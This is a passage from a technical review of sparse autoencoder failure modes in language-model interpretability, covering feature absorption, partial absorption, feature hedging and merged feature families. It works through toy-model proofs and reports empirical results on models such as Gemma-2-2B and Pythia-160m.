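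The parent latent now fires on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, so its recall is 0.8. Its precision is still 1, and its decoder still points exactly along feature 0. An analyst who looks at its strongest activations or its decoder will find a clean latent for feature 0 and no sign of the inputs it misses.

The hierarchy matters because the child feature never occurs without its parent. If the two features were independent, a child latent that wrote both directions would wrongly add the parent direction whenever the child occurred alone. Avoiding this error while still using one latent for the pair would take a third latent, as in the combination latents that Till described, and a four-latent SAE with four features has no extra latent. When the child occurs only with its parent, two latents can reconstruct every input exactly with at most one firing at a time. Absorption then reduces L0 without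 adding reconstruction error or using more latents. In the toy model, 0.40 features are active per input on average, and the absorbed dictionary represents them with 0.35 active latents.

### The loss at each degree of absorption

Chanin and colleagues support the experiment with a proof that absorption lowers the training loss. Let $f_1$ be the direction of the parent and $f_2$ the direction of the child, perpendicular and of length one. Each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. The SAE has a ReLU and no bias terms. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

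| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$ the dictionary is faithful, with one latent per feature. At $\delta = 1$ it is the absorbed dictionary of the toy model. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the activations of the parent and child latents.

Suppose only the parent feature is present, so the input is $f_1$. Because $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular, the parent latent's score is $(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot f_1 = 1$ and the child latent's score is $f_2 \cdot f_1 = 0$. The reconstruction is $f_1$, which matches the input.

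Now suppose that both features are present, so the input is $f_1 + f_2$. The child latent's score is 1. The parent latent's score is $(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta$, because the encoder subtracts $\delta$ for the child. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2 ,$$

which is also correct. The child latent supplies exactly as much of the parent's direction as the parent latent has stopped supplying. If neither feature is present, both latents are silent. The child never occurs alone, so there are no other cases, and the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$.

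That leaves the sparsity penalty. The activations add up to 1 when the parent occurs alone and to $2 - \delta$ when both features occur. Let $p_{10}$ be the probability of the parent alone and $p_{11}$ the probability of both. The expected L1 cost, before multiplication by $\lambda$, is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

The sparsity penalty has slope $-p_{11}$ in $\delta$, so it falls steadily as absorption increases, provided the child ever occurs. In the toy model, $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, so the penalty falls from 0.30 for the faithful dictionary to 0.25 for the absorbed one.

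The slope is a stronger result than the comparison of the two endpoints because it shows that even at $\delta = 0$, a small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Training with an L1 penalty would therefore move away from a faithful dictionary even if it started there.

### Unit-length decoders and other penalties

The proof has a loose end in how it measures the cost. The child latent's decoder direction, $f_2 + \delta f_1$, has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which grows from 1 to about 1.41. Training normally fixes decoder directions at length one, or weights the penalty by their length, so that longer directions can't lower the L1 cost. Under either rule the child latent effectively fires at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1, and the cost becomes

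$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}.$$

The table gives the cost in the toy model under the original proof, under the corrected L1 penalty, and under an L0 penalty, which counts active latents:

| $\delta$ | L1 cost in the proof | L1 cost with unit-length decoders | L0 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.255 | 0.272 | 0.30 |
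| 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

With the correction, the L1 penalty falls only to about 0.27, so the reduction is a little under 60% of the one claimed in the proof. The penalty still falls at every step, though more slowly as $\delta$ approaches 1, so the conclusion stands. The correction matters less when the child's own component is much stronger than the parent's. If it is $M$ times as strong, full absorption reduces the penalty by $1 + M - \sqrt{1+M^2}$ each time the two occur together, which is 0.59 for $M = 1$ and 0.94 for $M = 8$. The second figure is more realistic for word latents, judging by the "short" latent that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B. Its decoder has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, which corresponds to $M \approx 8$.

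The proof also compares only dictionaries in its own family, so it doesn't show whether another dictionary is better than full absorption. For two features and unit-length decoders, none is. When unit-length directions add up to a vector, their coefficients must sum to at least the vector's length. The coefficients in an exact reconstruction therefore sum to at least 1 for $f_1$ and at least $\sqrt{2}$ for $f_1 + f_2$. Full absorption reaches both minimums, and it is the only dictionary that does, because reaching them requires one latent pointing along $f_1$ and another along $f_1 + f_2$.

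An L0 penalty, by contrast, doesn't change as long as $\delta$ is below 1, because both latents still fire when both features are present. Moving from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 0.9$ therefore saves nothing, and the penalty drops only when the parent latent goes silent. In a JumpReLU SAE this can happen a little before $\delta = 1$, as soon as the parent latent's score, $1 - \delta$, falls below its threshold. The missing part of the parent's direction then adds $(1-\delta)^2$ to the squared error, so silencing the latent lowers the loss if this is less than $\lambda$. An L0 penalty thus makes full absorption just as attractive as in the original proof, but it doesn't steadily push a faithful dictionary toward it.

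Absorption can also be rewarded without a sparsity penalty. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs limit how many latents can be active, and absorption leaves more of them for other features. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on a toy model with 12 perpendicular features. Ten occurred independently, each with probability 0.15. The parent occurred with probability 0.4, and the child occurred in 60% of the inputs that contained the parent. The SAE again showed a clear absorption pattern.

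That setup favors absorption because an average input contains $10 \times 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14$ features, while the text gives $k = 2$. A faithful dictionary would need slightly more active latents than the SAE may use, so it would have to leave some features out. An absorbed dictionary needs only 1.90. (One figure caption gives $k = 12$, but no input has more than 12 features, so that value would impose no sparsity.) By the same reasoning, the incentive should vanish at $k = 3$, a case the paper does not report. The theory of Peng and colleagues is consistent with this explanation.

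### Whether training reaches the optimum

Training does not necessarily find the solution with the lower loss. It did in the toy model, but that model had only four features, all perpendicular to each other. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested a harder case with 256 features in 64 dimensions. The features formed 128 pairs, and the share of pairs with a parent and a child ranged from none to all. Feature strengths varied between 1 and 2. The SAEs had 256 or 512 latents, unit-length decoders and an L1 penalty.

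In 200 training runs, no SAE recovered all the features, and none had a latent that merged two of them. Plascencia counts a latent as merged if its direction is close to a weighted sum of two features and its cosine with each feature is at most 0.9. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median feature's best-matching latent had an average cosine of only 0.47 to 0.73 with it, depending on the setting. The latents also fired at 10 to 28 times the rate of the true features. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure also produced no merged latents, and doubling the training length in one setting changed almost nothing.

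This result is a reason not to infer what trained SAEs learn from the minimum of the loss. It is weaker evidence that absorption is rare. Each nested pair in these experiments occurred together about once in 1,024 inputs, compared with once in 20 in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, so absorbing any one pair would have lowered the loss very little. An SAE that has not found the parent feature also has no parent latent in which a gap could appear. Plascencia also suggests that the dense, crowded inputs and the plain L1 design may explain the difference from earlier toy models.

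In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of absorption that does not rely on a sparsity penalty. Their loss contains only the reconstruction error, and sparsity comes from the activation function. They consider a parent concept, such as "dog", that consists of several breeds. They prove that if there is an encoder in which one latent fires on all the breeds, there is another in which one breed has its own latent and the general latent fires on the rest. They connect such arrangements to partial minima, where training can get stuck. At a partial minimum, the loss cannot be lowered by changing only the decoder, or by changing only the encoder while each latent keeps responding to the same features.

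The theorem shows that gaps are possible and may persist once they arise, but it does not explain why training would reach them more often than the many other arrangements that also have partial minima. Its simplified loss also counts only inputs with a single feature present, so it leaves out the co-occurrence of parent and child, the factor that differed between the two runs of the four-feature toy model. The sparsity argument explains why the runs had different results. It also predicts that absorption should increase as L0 falls, which Chanin and colleagues observed in SAEs trained on language models. Partial minima may still help explain why some gaps survive long training.

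### Partial absorption

Features in a real model are unlikely to have the same strength every time. Chanin and colleagues therefore repeated the toy experiment with small random variations in the strength of the parent. In a separate run they kept the strengths fixed but let the child occur without its parent 5% of the time. The table shows the published activations for some sample inputs:

| Run | Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
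|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

In both runs, the parent latent still fires alongside the child latent, but more weakly than it should, an effect called *partial absorption*. In the first run, the parent latent also does not fire at all when the parent feature is weak enough.

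Setting $\delta = 0.78$ in the proof, with a decoder of length one, reproduces these numbers almost exactly. The child latent should then fire at $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} = 1.27$ and supply 0.78 of the parent's direction. If the parent has strength 1.00, the parent latent has to add the remaining 0.22. At strength 0.90 it adds 0.12, and at 0.75 it adds nothing.

Full absorption is no longer the best solution here, because the child latent writes the two directions in a fixed ratio and can't write more of the parent on inputs where the parent is stronger. The parent latent can correct a shortfall by firing weakly, but it can't correct an excess, because activations are never negative. With $\delta = 1$, the reconstruction would contain too much of the parent whenever the parent's strength was below 1. A lower $\delta$ avoids most of this error and keeps most of the L1 reduction.

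In the second run $\delta$ is only about 0.32, because absorption now causes an error when the child occurs alone and its latent still writes some of the parent's direction. At an activation of 0.95, the latent adds about 0.29 of a parent that isn't there, and the squared error on that input is about 0.09. For small $\delta$, absorption lowers the loss on inputs with both features in proportion to $\delta$, but raises the error on inputs with the child alone in proportion to $\delta^2$. A little absorption therefore lowers the total loss however weak the L1 penalty is, and a stronger penalty favors more. Many real relations, like the one between rackets and tennis, hold only most of the time, and they should still produce weakened parent latents.

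An L0 penalty should produce fewer weak activations, because it penalizes a parent latent that fires at 0.12 as much as one that fires at 1.00. If the parent feature has strength $m$ and the child latent supplies $\delta$ of its direction, a correction from the parent latent removes a squared error of $(m - \delta)^2$. This lowers the loss only if it exceeds $\lambda$, the penalty for each active latent. Small corrections should therefore disappear, which also removes the visible hint that the parent is present.

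Partial absorption also makes activation strengths hard to interpret. In the first run, the parent latent fires at 1.00 on one input and at 0.22 on another, although the parent feature is equally strong in both. An analyst who treats anything below half the usual activation as noise would conclude that the second input lacks the feature.

### Compressed code or misleading latent

Absorption loses no information in the basic toy model. If the child feature always implies the parent, the parent latent need not fire when the child latent does, just as someone who writes "poodle" needn't add "dog". On this view, the gaps in the parent latent's firing are a reasonable way to keep the code sparse. They might even be useful, because the SAE can leave a latent inactive in this way only where one feature implies another. Chanin and colleagues suggest that future work could let absorption happen and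 use the resulting mismatch between encoder and decoder to recover the hierarchy, though they caution that a mismatch may have other causes.

The proof's dictionary shows what to look for. These are the cosines for parent and child components of equal strength:

| | Faithful ($\delta = 0$) | Fully absorbed ($\delta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |
| Between the two encoder directions | 0 | −0.71 |
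| Between each latent's encoder and its own decoder | 1 | 0.71 |

A pair of latents with similar decoders and opposed encoders is therefore a candidate for absorption. An SAE with tied weights cannot form such a pair, because its encoder must copy its decoder, so tying the weights is a possible remedy. The cosines are symmetric, so they can't be used alone to identify which latent is the parent. The analyst also needs firing rates, which can mislead because a parent latent that has lost many of its inputs to children may fire less often than one of them.

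A more basic problem is that the same weights can arise without any hierarchy. Suppose the model has no "starts with S" feature, only two mutually exclusive concepts whose directions happen to overlap, one along $f_1$ and the other along $f_1 + f_2$. The activations and the best dictionary would be identical to those in the toy model. Each encoder would have to subtract the other concept to tell the two apart. Calling this absorption assumes that the parent is a feature in its own right. That assumption is reasonable for first letters, where hundreds of words share a direction that a single probe can find, but much less secure for a pair of latents chosen by their weights.

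The mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder varies widely across real SAEs, so its size probably reflects the model and the training method at least as much as hierarchy. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measures the cosine similarity between the two in two open collections of SAEs. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, the average is about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. It is much lower in the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found a median of 0.94 for Pythia-160m, a small open model, in a set of latents that responded most often to 50 families of nouns.

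A close match between encoder and decoder does not rule out absorption either. When the child's own component is $M$ times as strong as the parent's, the parent latent's encoder has to subtract only $1/M$ of the child's direction to stay silent. With $M = 8$, the encoder's cosine with its own decoder would be 0.99, and the latent would still be silent whenever the child is present. The L1 saving is also largest for strong children, so the mismatch is easy to see in a toy model where all features have strength 1, but may be almost invisible where absorption saves the most L1.

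The argument against treating absorption as a harmless code rests on how people use SAEs. Chanin and colleagues worry most about latents meant to track concepts such as bias or deception. Suppose a latent fires on deceptive text except for lies about money, where a narrower latent fires instead. The reconstruction still contains "deception" for those lies, but anyone watching only the general latent would conclude that it is absent. The words that a first-letter latent misses are easy to list, but there may be no list to check a deception latent against, and the people who need that latent are the ones without reliable labels.

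Absorption also makes interventions misleading. Setting the parent latent to zero removes the parent feature from some inputs but leaves it in place where the child latent supplies it. Setting the child latent to zero removes both features, so an experimenter may credit the child feature with the parent's effects.

In principle, an analyst can fill the gaps by adding up every latent's contribution to the parent's direction. In the proof's dictionary, the parent latent contributes $1 - \delta$ and the child latent $\delta$, so the total is 1 whenever the parent is present. But this total is the reconstruction measured along the parent latent's decoder direction, so the analyst is using a linear probe with a direction taken from the SAE instead of detecting the parent from the sparse code. The probe needs no labels, but it also picks up small contributions from every other latent whose decoder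 direction isn't perpendicular to the parent's, which is most latents when the space has far more features than dimensions.

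## Feature hedging and merged families

Absorption can occur only when the SAE has a latent for the child. An SAE too narrow to have one can either leave the child out or mix some of it into the parent's latent. *Feature Hedging*, by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, shows that training leads to the mixture, and calls the result *feature hedging*. Hedging and absorption are easy to confuse because they can affect the same parent and child, but they damage the parent latent in opposite ways. In a third failure, one latent for a whole family replaces the latents for its members. This can also be confusing, because the study that analyses it calls it absorption.

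### One latent for a parent and its child

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso began with a single-latent SAE. Their data contained two perpendicular features of strength 1 in a 50-dimensional space. The parent $f_1$ occurred alone in 20% of inputs and with the child $f_2$ in 5%, and the child never occurred without the parent. Ideally the latent would track the parent and ignore the child, but the trained latent included some of the child. In both its encoder and its decoder, its cosine with $f_2$ was about a quarter of its cosine with $f_1$.

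Squared error alone explains the mixture. Suppose the encoder and decoder share one direction, $l = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$, and there are no biases. The SAE reconstructs $x$ as $(l\cdot x)\,l$, which leaves a squared error of $\lVert x\rVert^2 - (l \cdot x)^2$. For the parent alone, this is $\sin^2\theta$. For both features together, it is $2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 = 1 - \sin 2\theta$. With $p_{10}$ and $p_{11}$ again standing for the probabilities of the parent alone and of both features, the expected error is

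$$p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

At $\theta = 0$ the latent points exactly along the parent, and the error of 0.05 comes entirely from the missing child. A small tilt towards the child adds error in proportion to $\theta^2$ when the parent is alone, but removes error in proportion to $\theta$ when both are present. Some tilt therefore lowers the error if the two features ever occur together. The error is lowest where $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{11}/p_{10}$, which is 0.5 here. That gives an angle of about 13 degrees and a child component 0.24 times as large as the parent's, close to the quarter in the trained SAE. The error at this angle is 0.038.

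The more often the child occurs with the parent, the larger its share. If the parent occurs alone in 10% of inputs and with the child in 30%, the child's component is 0.85 times the parent's. The researchers plotted the loss for this case and for the reverse proportions, and the minimum lay between $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ in both cases.

In the first example, the hedged latent still fires on exactly the inputs that contain the parent, but its output is wrong. When the parent occurs alone, the latent adds about 0.22 of the absent child. When both occur, it adds only 0.28 of the child and too much of the parent. An absorbed parent latent, by contrast, has a clean decoder direction but fails to fire on some inputs that contain the parent.

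A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the latent already fires whenever the child is present, so mixing in the child adds no firings. An L1 penalty discourages the mixing slightly, since the latent fires more strongly when both features occur. But in the calculation above, $\lambda$ would have to reach 2 to remove the incentive to mix, and at that value the penalty for firing on the parent alone would exceed the error it removes.

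Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy either. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso kept the parent-like feature at 25% and varied how often the other feature occurred with and without it:

| Relation | $f_2$ when $f_1$ is present | $f_2$ when $f_1$ is absent | What the latent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | $f_1$ only |
| Parent and child | 20% | 0% | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$, unless the L1 penalty is strong |
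| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ |

In the independent case, the decoder bias took up the second feature at strength 0.2, its average value. Once a bias accounts for the averages, the latent gains only from features that occur together more or less often than chance. (For the parent and child, including a bias changes the predicted ratio from 0.24 to 0.25.)

Sparsity prevents hedging only in the positively correlated case. In that case, $f_2$ sometimes occurs alone, and a latent that contains some of $f_2$ would fire on those inputs too. Hedging appeared with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not with 0.1. A negative component of $f_2$ never makes the latent fire more often, so no penalty removed it.

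With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both features exactly in the correlated and anti-correlated cases, even at the low penalty, so the hedging was caused by too little width. For a parent and child, however, adding the second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

### Hedging in language-model SAEs

*Feature Hedging* measures what existing latents lose when an SAE gains new ones, because a language model's true features are unknown and latents can't be compared with them directly. If a latent includes part of a feature that has no latent of its own, it should lose that part once the feature gets one.

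The researchers trained an SAE on 250 million tokens and made two copies. They added 64 latents to one copy, then trained both on the same additional 250 million tokens. For each original latent, they compared the decoder directions in the two copies and measured how much of the difference lay in the space spanned by the 64 new latents. They subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. The *hedging degree* is the average of this result over all the original latents. They compared decoders because absorption leaves the parent's decoder unchanged, so a change in it should indicate hedging.

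In SAEs of Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree fell as width grew but never reached zero. It was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wider ones. SAEs trained with BatchTopK showed more hedging than those trained with an L1 penalty, perhaps because L1 suppresses hedging between positively correlated features, as it does in the toy model.

The decline with width is hard to interpret, though. Adding 64 latents enlarges the smallest SAE by half but the largest by only 0.1%. A latent in a wide SAE may contain parts of many missing features and still hardly change, because the 64 new latents capture few of those features. The random baseline is also lenient, since both the new latents and the changes in the old ones probably lie in directions where the model's activations vary most. Some of the measured overlap could therefore arise without hedging.

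In one case study of the kind of change the measure is meant to capture, researchers added a single latent to an 8,192-latent SAE, and it came to fire on CSS stylesheets included in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of this new direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets. The attribute also appears in links to other kinds of files, so the "rel" latent resembles a parent and the stylesheet latent its child.

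If a language model has far more features than any SAE has latents, some hedging is unavoidable. Templeton and colleagues' widest SAEs still missed features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) build the same shortage into a synthetic benchmark in *SynthSAEBench*. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents for data with 16,384 known features, which include hierarchies and other correlations. None of the SAE designs they tested performed perfectly.

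### Too few active latents

A wide enough SAE can still hedge if too few of its latents are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a BatchTopK SAE on five features, with a latent for each. Each input contained two features on average, and one feature was positively correlated with the other four. The SAE learned every feature with an L0 of 2, but with an L0 of 1.8 it drifted away from the correct dictionary, even though training had started there. The latents for the other four features each took in some of the correlated feature. When the correlation was negative, they took in a negative amount of it. The researchers suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together.

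A larger test used 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary containing the true features. The usual comparison of SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity would therefore favour the wrong dictionary. Too high an L0 also mixed features but left many latents correct, whereas too low an L0 affected all of them.

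Their proof uses an SAE with two latents, only one of which may fire per input, and its numerical example shows how close hedging and absorption are in this setting. The first feature, $f_1$, occurs alone in 40% of inputs and with the second, $f_2$, in another 40%, while $f_2$ never occurs alone. Keeping one latent on $f_2$ and tilting the other from $f_1$ toward $f_2$ lowers the expected error from 0.4 to about 0.15. Latents along $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, which form the absorbed dictionary, would reduce it to zero. Tying the encoder to the decoder, as in the proof, would not prevent this kind of absorption, because the limit on active latents silences the parent when the other latent scores higher.

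Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and measured the average similarity between their decoder directions, which should rise when latents share components. It rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built from a few latents worked best near that value. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. The similarity measure can't distinguish hedging from absorption, because absorption also makes a child latent's decoder direction similar to its parent's.

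*Feature Hedging* reports that L0 has only a minor effect on the hedging degree. This seems to conflict with these results, but the hedging degree measures only what is removed from a latent when new latents are added. If a limit on active latents causes the mixing, adding more latents won't necessarily remove it.

### Hedging and absorption compared

The two failures differ as follows:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
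|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Squared error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Latents for the two features | One | Two |
| Effect on the parent latent's encoder | Gains some of the child | Subtracts some of the child |
| Effect on the parent latent's decoder | Gains some of the child | None |
| Relation between the features | Any correlation, positive or negative | One implies the other, at least usually |
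| Effect of a wider SAE | Less hedging | More absorption |

The encoder and decoder rows describe the simplest case, a parent with one child. They suggest a way to tell hedging from absorption when a probe for the child is available. A hedged parent latent has a positive component of the child in both its encoder and decoder, while an absorbed one has a negative component in its encoder only. The test is less reliable when the child's own component is strong, because absorption then requires only a small subtraction.

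Changing an SAE's width can't fix both hedging and absorption. If a parent feature has a latent but its child doesn't, the parent's latent hedges, and giving the child its own latent makes absorption possible. An SAE wide enough to have separate latents for "fruit" and "apple" may absorb "fruit" into "apple" while the "apple" latent hedges over varieties of apple that have no latents yet. Training a narrower SAE to reduce absorption should produce general latents with fewer gaps but less precise decoder directions. Matryoshka SAEs, which make their first few latents reconstruct the input without the rest, face the same trade-off.

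Raising L0 is different, because a low L0 encourages both failures. The toy results suggest raising it only until it matches the number of features present. For a narrow SAE, the target is lower. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained 25-latent SAEs on their 50-feature data, the latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number present among the 25 most common features. Even then, the latents contained some of the features that had no latent of their own.

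### A family merged into one direction

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues call merging "absorption" and ask when a single latent for a family such as fruit gives a lower loss than separate latents for its members. The 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes hedging as merging correlated components into a single latent. This definition fits the merged family better than the usual sense of absorption does.

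The theory begins with a parent direction $v$ of length one and a set of directions $r_i$, also of length one, that are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other. Child $i$ has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $\alpha$ sets how much of the child is its own. If $k$ children are present, the activation is

$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i ,$$

where $S$ is the set of children present. The parent has no strength of its own here and simply grows with the number of children. The loss is squared error plus $\lambda$ for every active latent.

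An SAE with a latent for every child can reconstruct $x$ exactly with $k$ latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$. An SAE with only a parent latent writes $k\,v$. It loses all the $r_i$ components, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$, and pays $\lambda$ for one active latent. The parent latent is at least as cheap when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, or

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

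With one child present, the parent latent never has the lower loss, whatever the penalty. With more children, it has the lower loss once the penalty exceeds a threshold, which approaches $\alpha^2$ as the number of children grows. For $k = 3$ children and $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.75, and both options have a loss of 2.25 at that penalty.

This threshold compares only two options, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They also consider a parent latent combined with latents for some of the $r_i$, and prove that it never beats both pure options at the same penalty. But an SAE with child latents has another choice, which is to fire only some of them, more strongly. In the example, firing two of the three at 1.4 times their usual strength leaves an error of 0.7:

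| $\lambda$ | Three child latents | Two of the three | Parent latent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 2.50 |

Between $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, this third option has the lowest loss of the three, so the threshold is a good but inexact estimate of where the parent latent becomes the better choice here.

Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$, and the observed transition differed from the prediction by at most about 5%. The test involved no training. It calculated the loss for each of the two options on random inputs and recorded when the parent had the lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more active children. The agreement therefore mostly confirms the algebra and the decision to summarise each family by its most common number of active children.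 In a harder test on trained TopK SAEs, the transition appeared within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 cases. The four exceptions were all in families of 16, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own components.

### The WordNet families

Zhang and colleagues ran a test on a real model, Pythia-160m, using SAEs with 32,768 latents, up to 32 of which can fire on each input. They took families of nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words under broader terms. The discovery set contained 50 families, each with 4 to 10 single-token children.

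They preregistered a measure based on firing. For each family, they found the latent that was most often the strongest on the children and recorded the share of inputs on which it was strongest. A family with a lower threshold should merge more readily, so this share should fall as the threshold rises. The correlation between the two was +0.41, which was a failure because they had committed to counting −0.6 or lower as a success and anything above −0.3 as a failure.

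Chance explains much of this. In a family of $K$ children, if each child had its own strongest latent, one of those latents would still be the strongest on $1/K$ of the inputs. The share therefore tends to be higher in small families, which also have higher thresholds in the formula used. After the researchers subtracted $1/K$, the correlations were close to zero. The correlation did not reach the required −0.6 with any of three ways of estimating the parent direction, at any of four layers, or in a larger model.

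They then developed a second measure, based on decoder directions. It compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match the directions of its children, on average. A larger gap between the two indicates a family that the dictionary represents more through its parent. Zhang and colleagues chose the details on the discovery set, froze them, and applied them to new families. The table shows the correlations between the gap and the predicted threshold after controlling for family size:

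| Layer | Discovery families | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 (50 families) | −0.605 (75 families) |
| 11 | −0.933 (50 families) | −0.914 (41 families) |

The correlations have the predicted sign and are almost as strong on the held-out families. Families built from randomly chosen children did not reproduce them in 500 draws. Zhang and colleagues froze the measure before the second test, so it is unlikely that they just fitted quirks of the first 50 families.

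The frozen test can't establish that the measure captures what the theory describes. The formula uses the number of children present in an input, but the WordNet test uses the size of the family instead. For families of 4 to 10, the factor $K/(K-1)$ varies only from 1.33 to 1.11, and the correlation controls for $K$ anyway. The remaining variation in the threshold comes mostly from the estimate of $\alpha^2$, which is how far the children's activations spread around their shared direction. The result may therefore show only that tightly grouped families have decoder directions closer to their centre, which many theories would predict. Random groups don't rule this out, because they lack the tight centre that would produce the pattern. The sparsity setting was also the same for every family, so the test did not check whether families merge when $\lambda$ crosses the threshold.

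The shared direction was the family's average activation at layer 6 and the direction along which the children varied most at layer 11, where the average did not beat the random groups.

### Interventions and the argument against hedging

Zhang and colleagues next summed the activations of one to four children and passed the result through the SAE. The response along the parent direction rose with the number of children, with a rank correlation of 0.96 at layer 6. Almost any encoder that responds to the shared direction should show the same rise, since adding vectors with a common component makes that component larger.

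They also added family directions to the model's activations at layer 6 and measured how much the model's preference for the correct parent category changed:

| Change to the activations | Median shift |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the child direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the reversed parent direction | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Remove the parent direction | −0.0086 |

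The reversed and random directions show that the effect depends on the family direction, not just on disturbing the model. But the parent and child directions had the same effect to four decimal places. Some similarity is expected, because in the theory every child direction contains $v$, but a match this close might mean that the two injected vectors were nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the family's directions as a group, not to a separate parent latent. Removing the parent direction had only a sixth of the effect of adding it, so there is only weak evidence that the model relies on this direction in ordinary use.

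A more basic problem with the argument that hedging doesn't explain the results is that Zhang and colleagues treat hedging as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder. They point to the close match between the two in the latents they examined. But *Feature Hedging* describes hedging as changing both in the same way, which would produce a close match. A mismatch would instead suggest ordinary absorption.

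Changing the SAE's width would be a better test. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of latents, so a wider SAE with the same sparsity pressure should merge the same families, whereas hedging should decrease as missing features get their own latents. In the researchers' diagnostics, the preregistered measure did change with width. They took this as a sign that the theory may not apply to real SAEs, but the measure also depends on family size, so the result doesn't settle the question.

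## Measuring absorption in language models

A language model's true features are unknown, so to measure absorption researchers need a general concept whose presence they can establish without looking at the SAE. They also need evidence that another latent supplies the concept's direction where the expected latent does not activate.

### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues used a token's first letter as the parent concept. They kept only tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space. This gives 26 parent concepts that vary widely in frequency, each with many possible children.

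If the model couldn't identify a token's first letter, a first-letter latent that failed to fire on that token would be weak evidence of absorption. With ten worked examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B identified first letters accurately for tokens of every length, although it spelled whole tokens less accurately as they got longer.

Each prompt ends just before the model should name the first letter of a given word, so researchers can measure a latent's effect on the answer. The score is the model's logit for the correct letter (the raw number that is converted into a probability) minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. They insert the SAE at that word's position and add its reconstruction error back, so the score changes only when they alter a latent.

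"A is for Absorption" first tested how well single latents detect a token's first letter. For each letter, the researchers chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the linear probe's direction. Usually one or two latents per letter were clearly more similar than the rest. No Gemma Scope SAE matched the probe's F1 score. The letter latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. Average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0–12 and 50–100 in later layers. The researchers warn against treating these values as optimal, because rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

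Absorption could explain the low recall but not the low precision.

### The latent that misses "short"

In the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its decoder direction is clearly closer to the probe's direction than any other latent's is, and its F1 is 0.81. In a sample prompt with several S-words, it fires on all of them except "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it.

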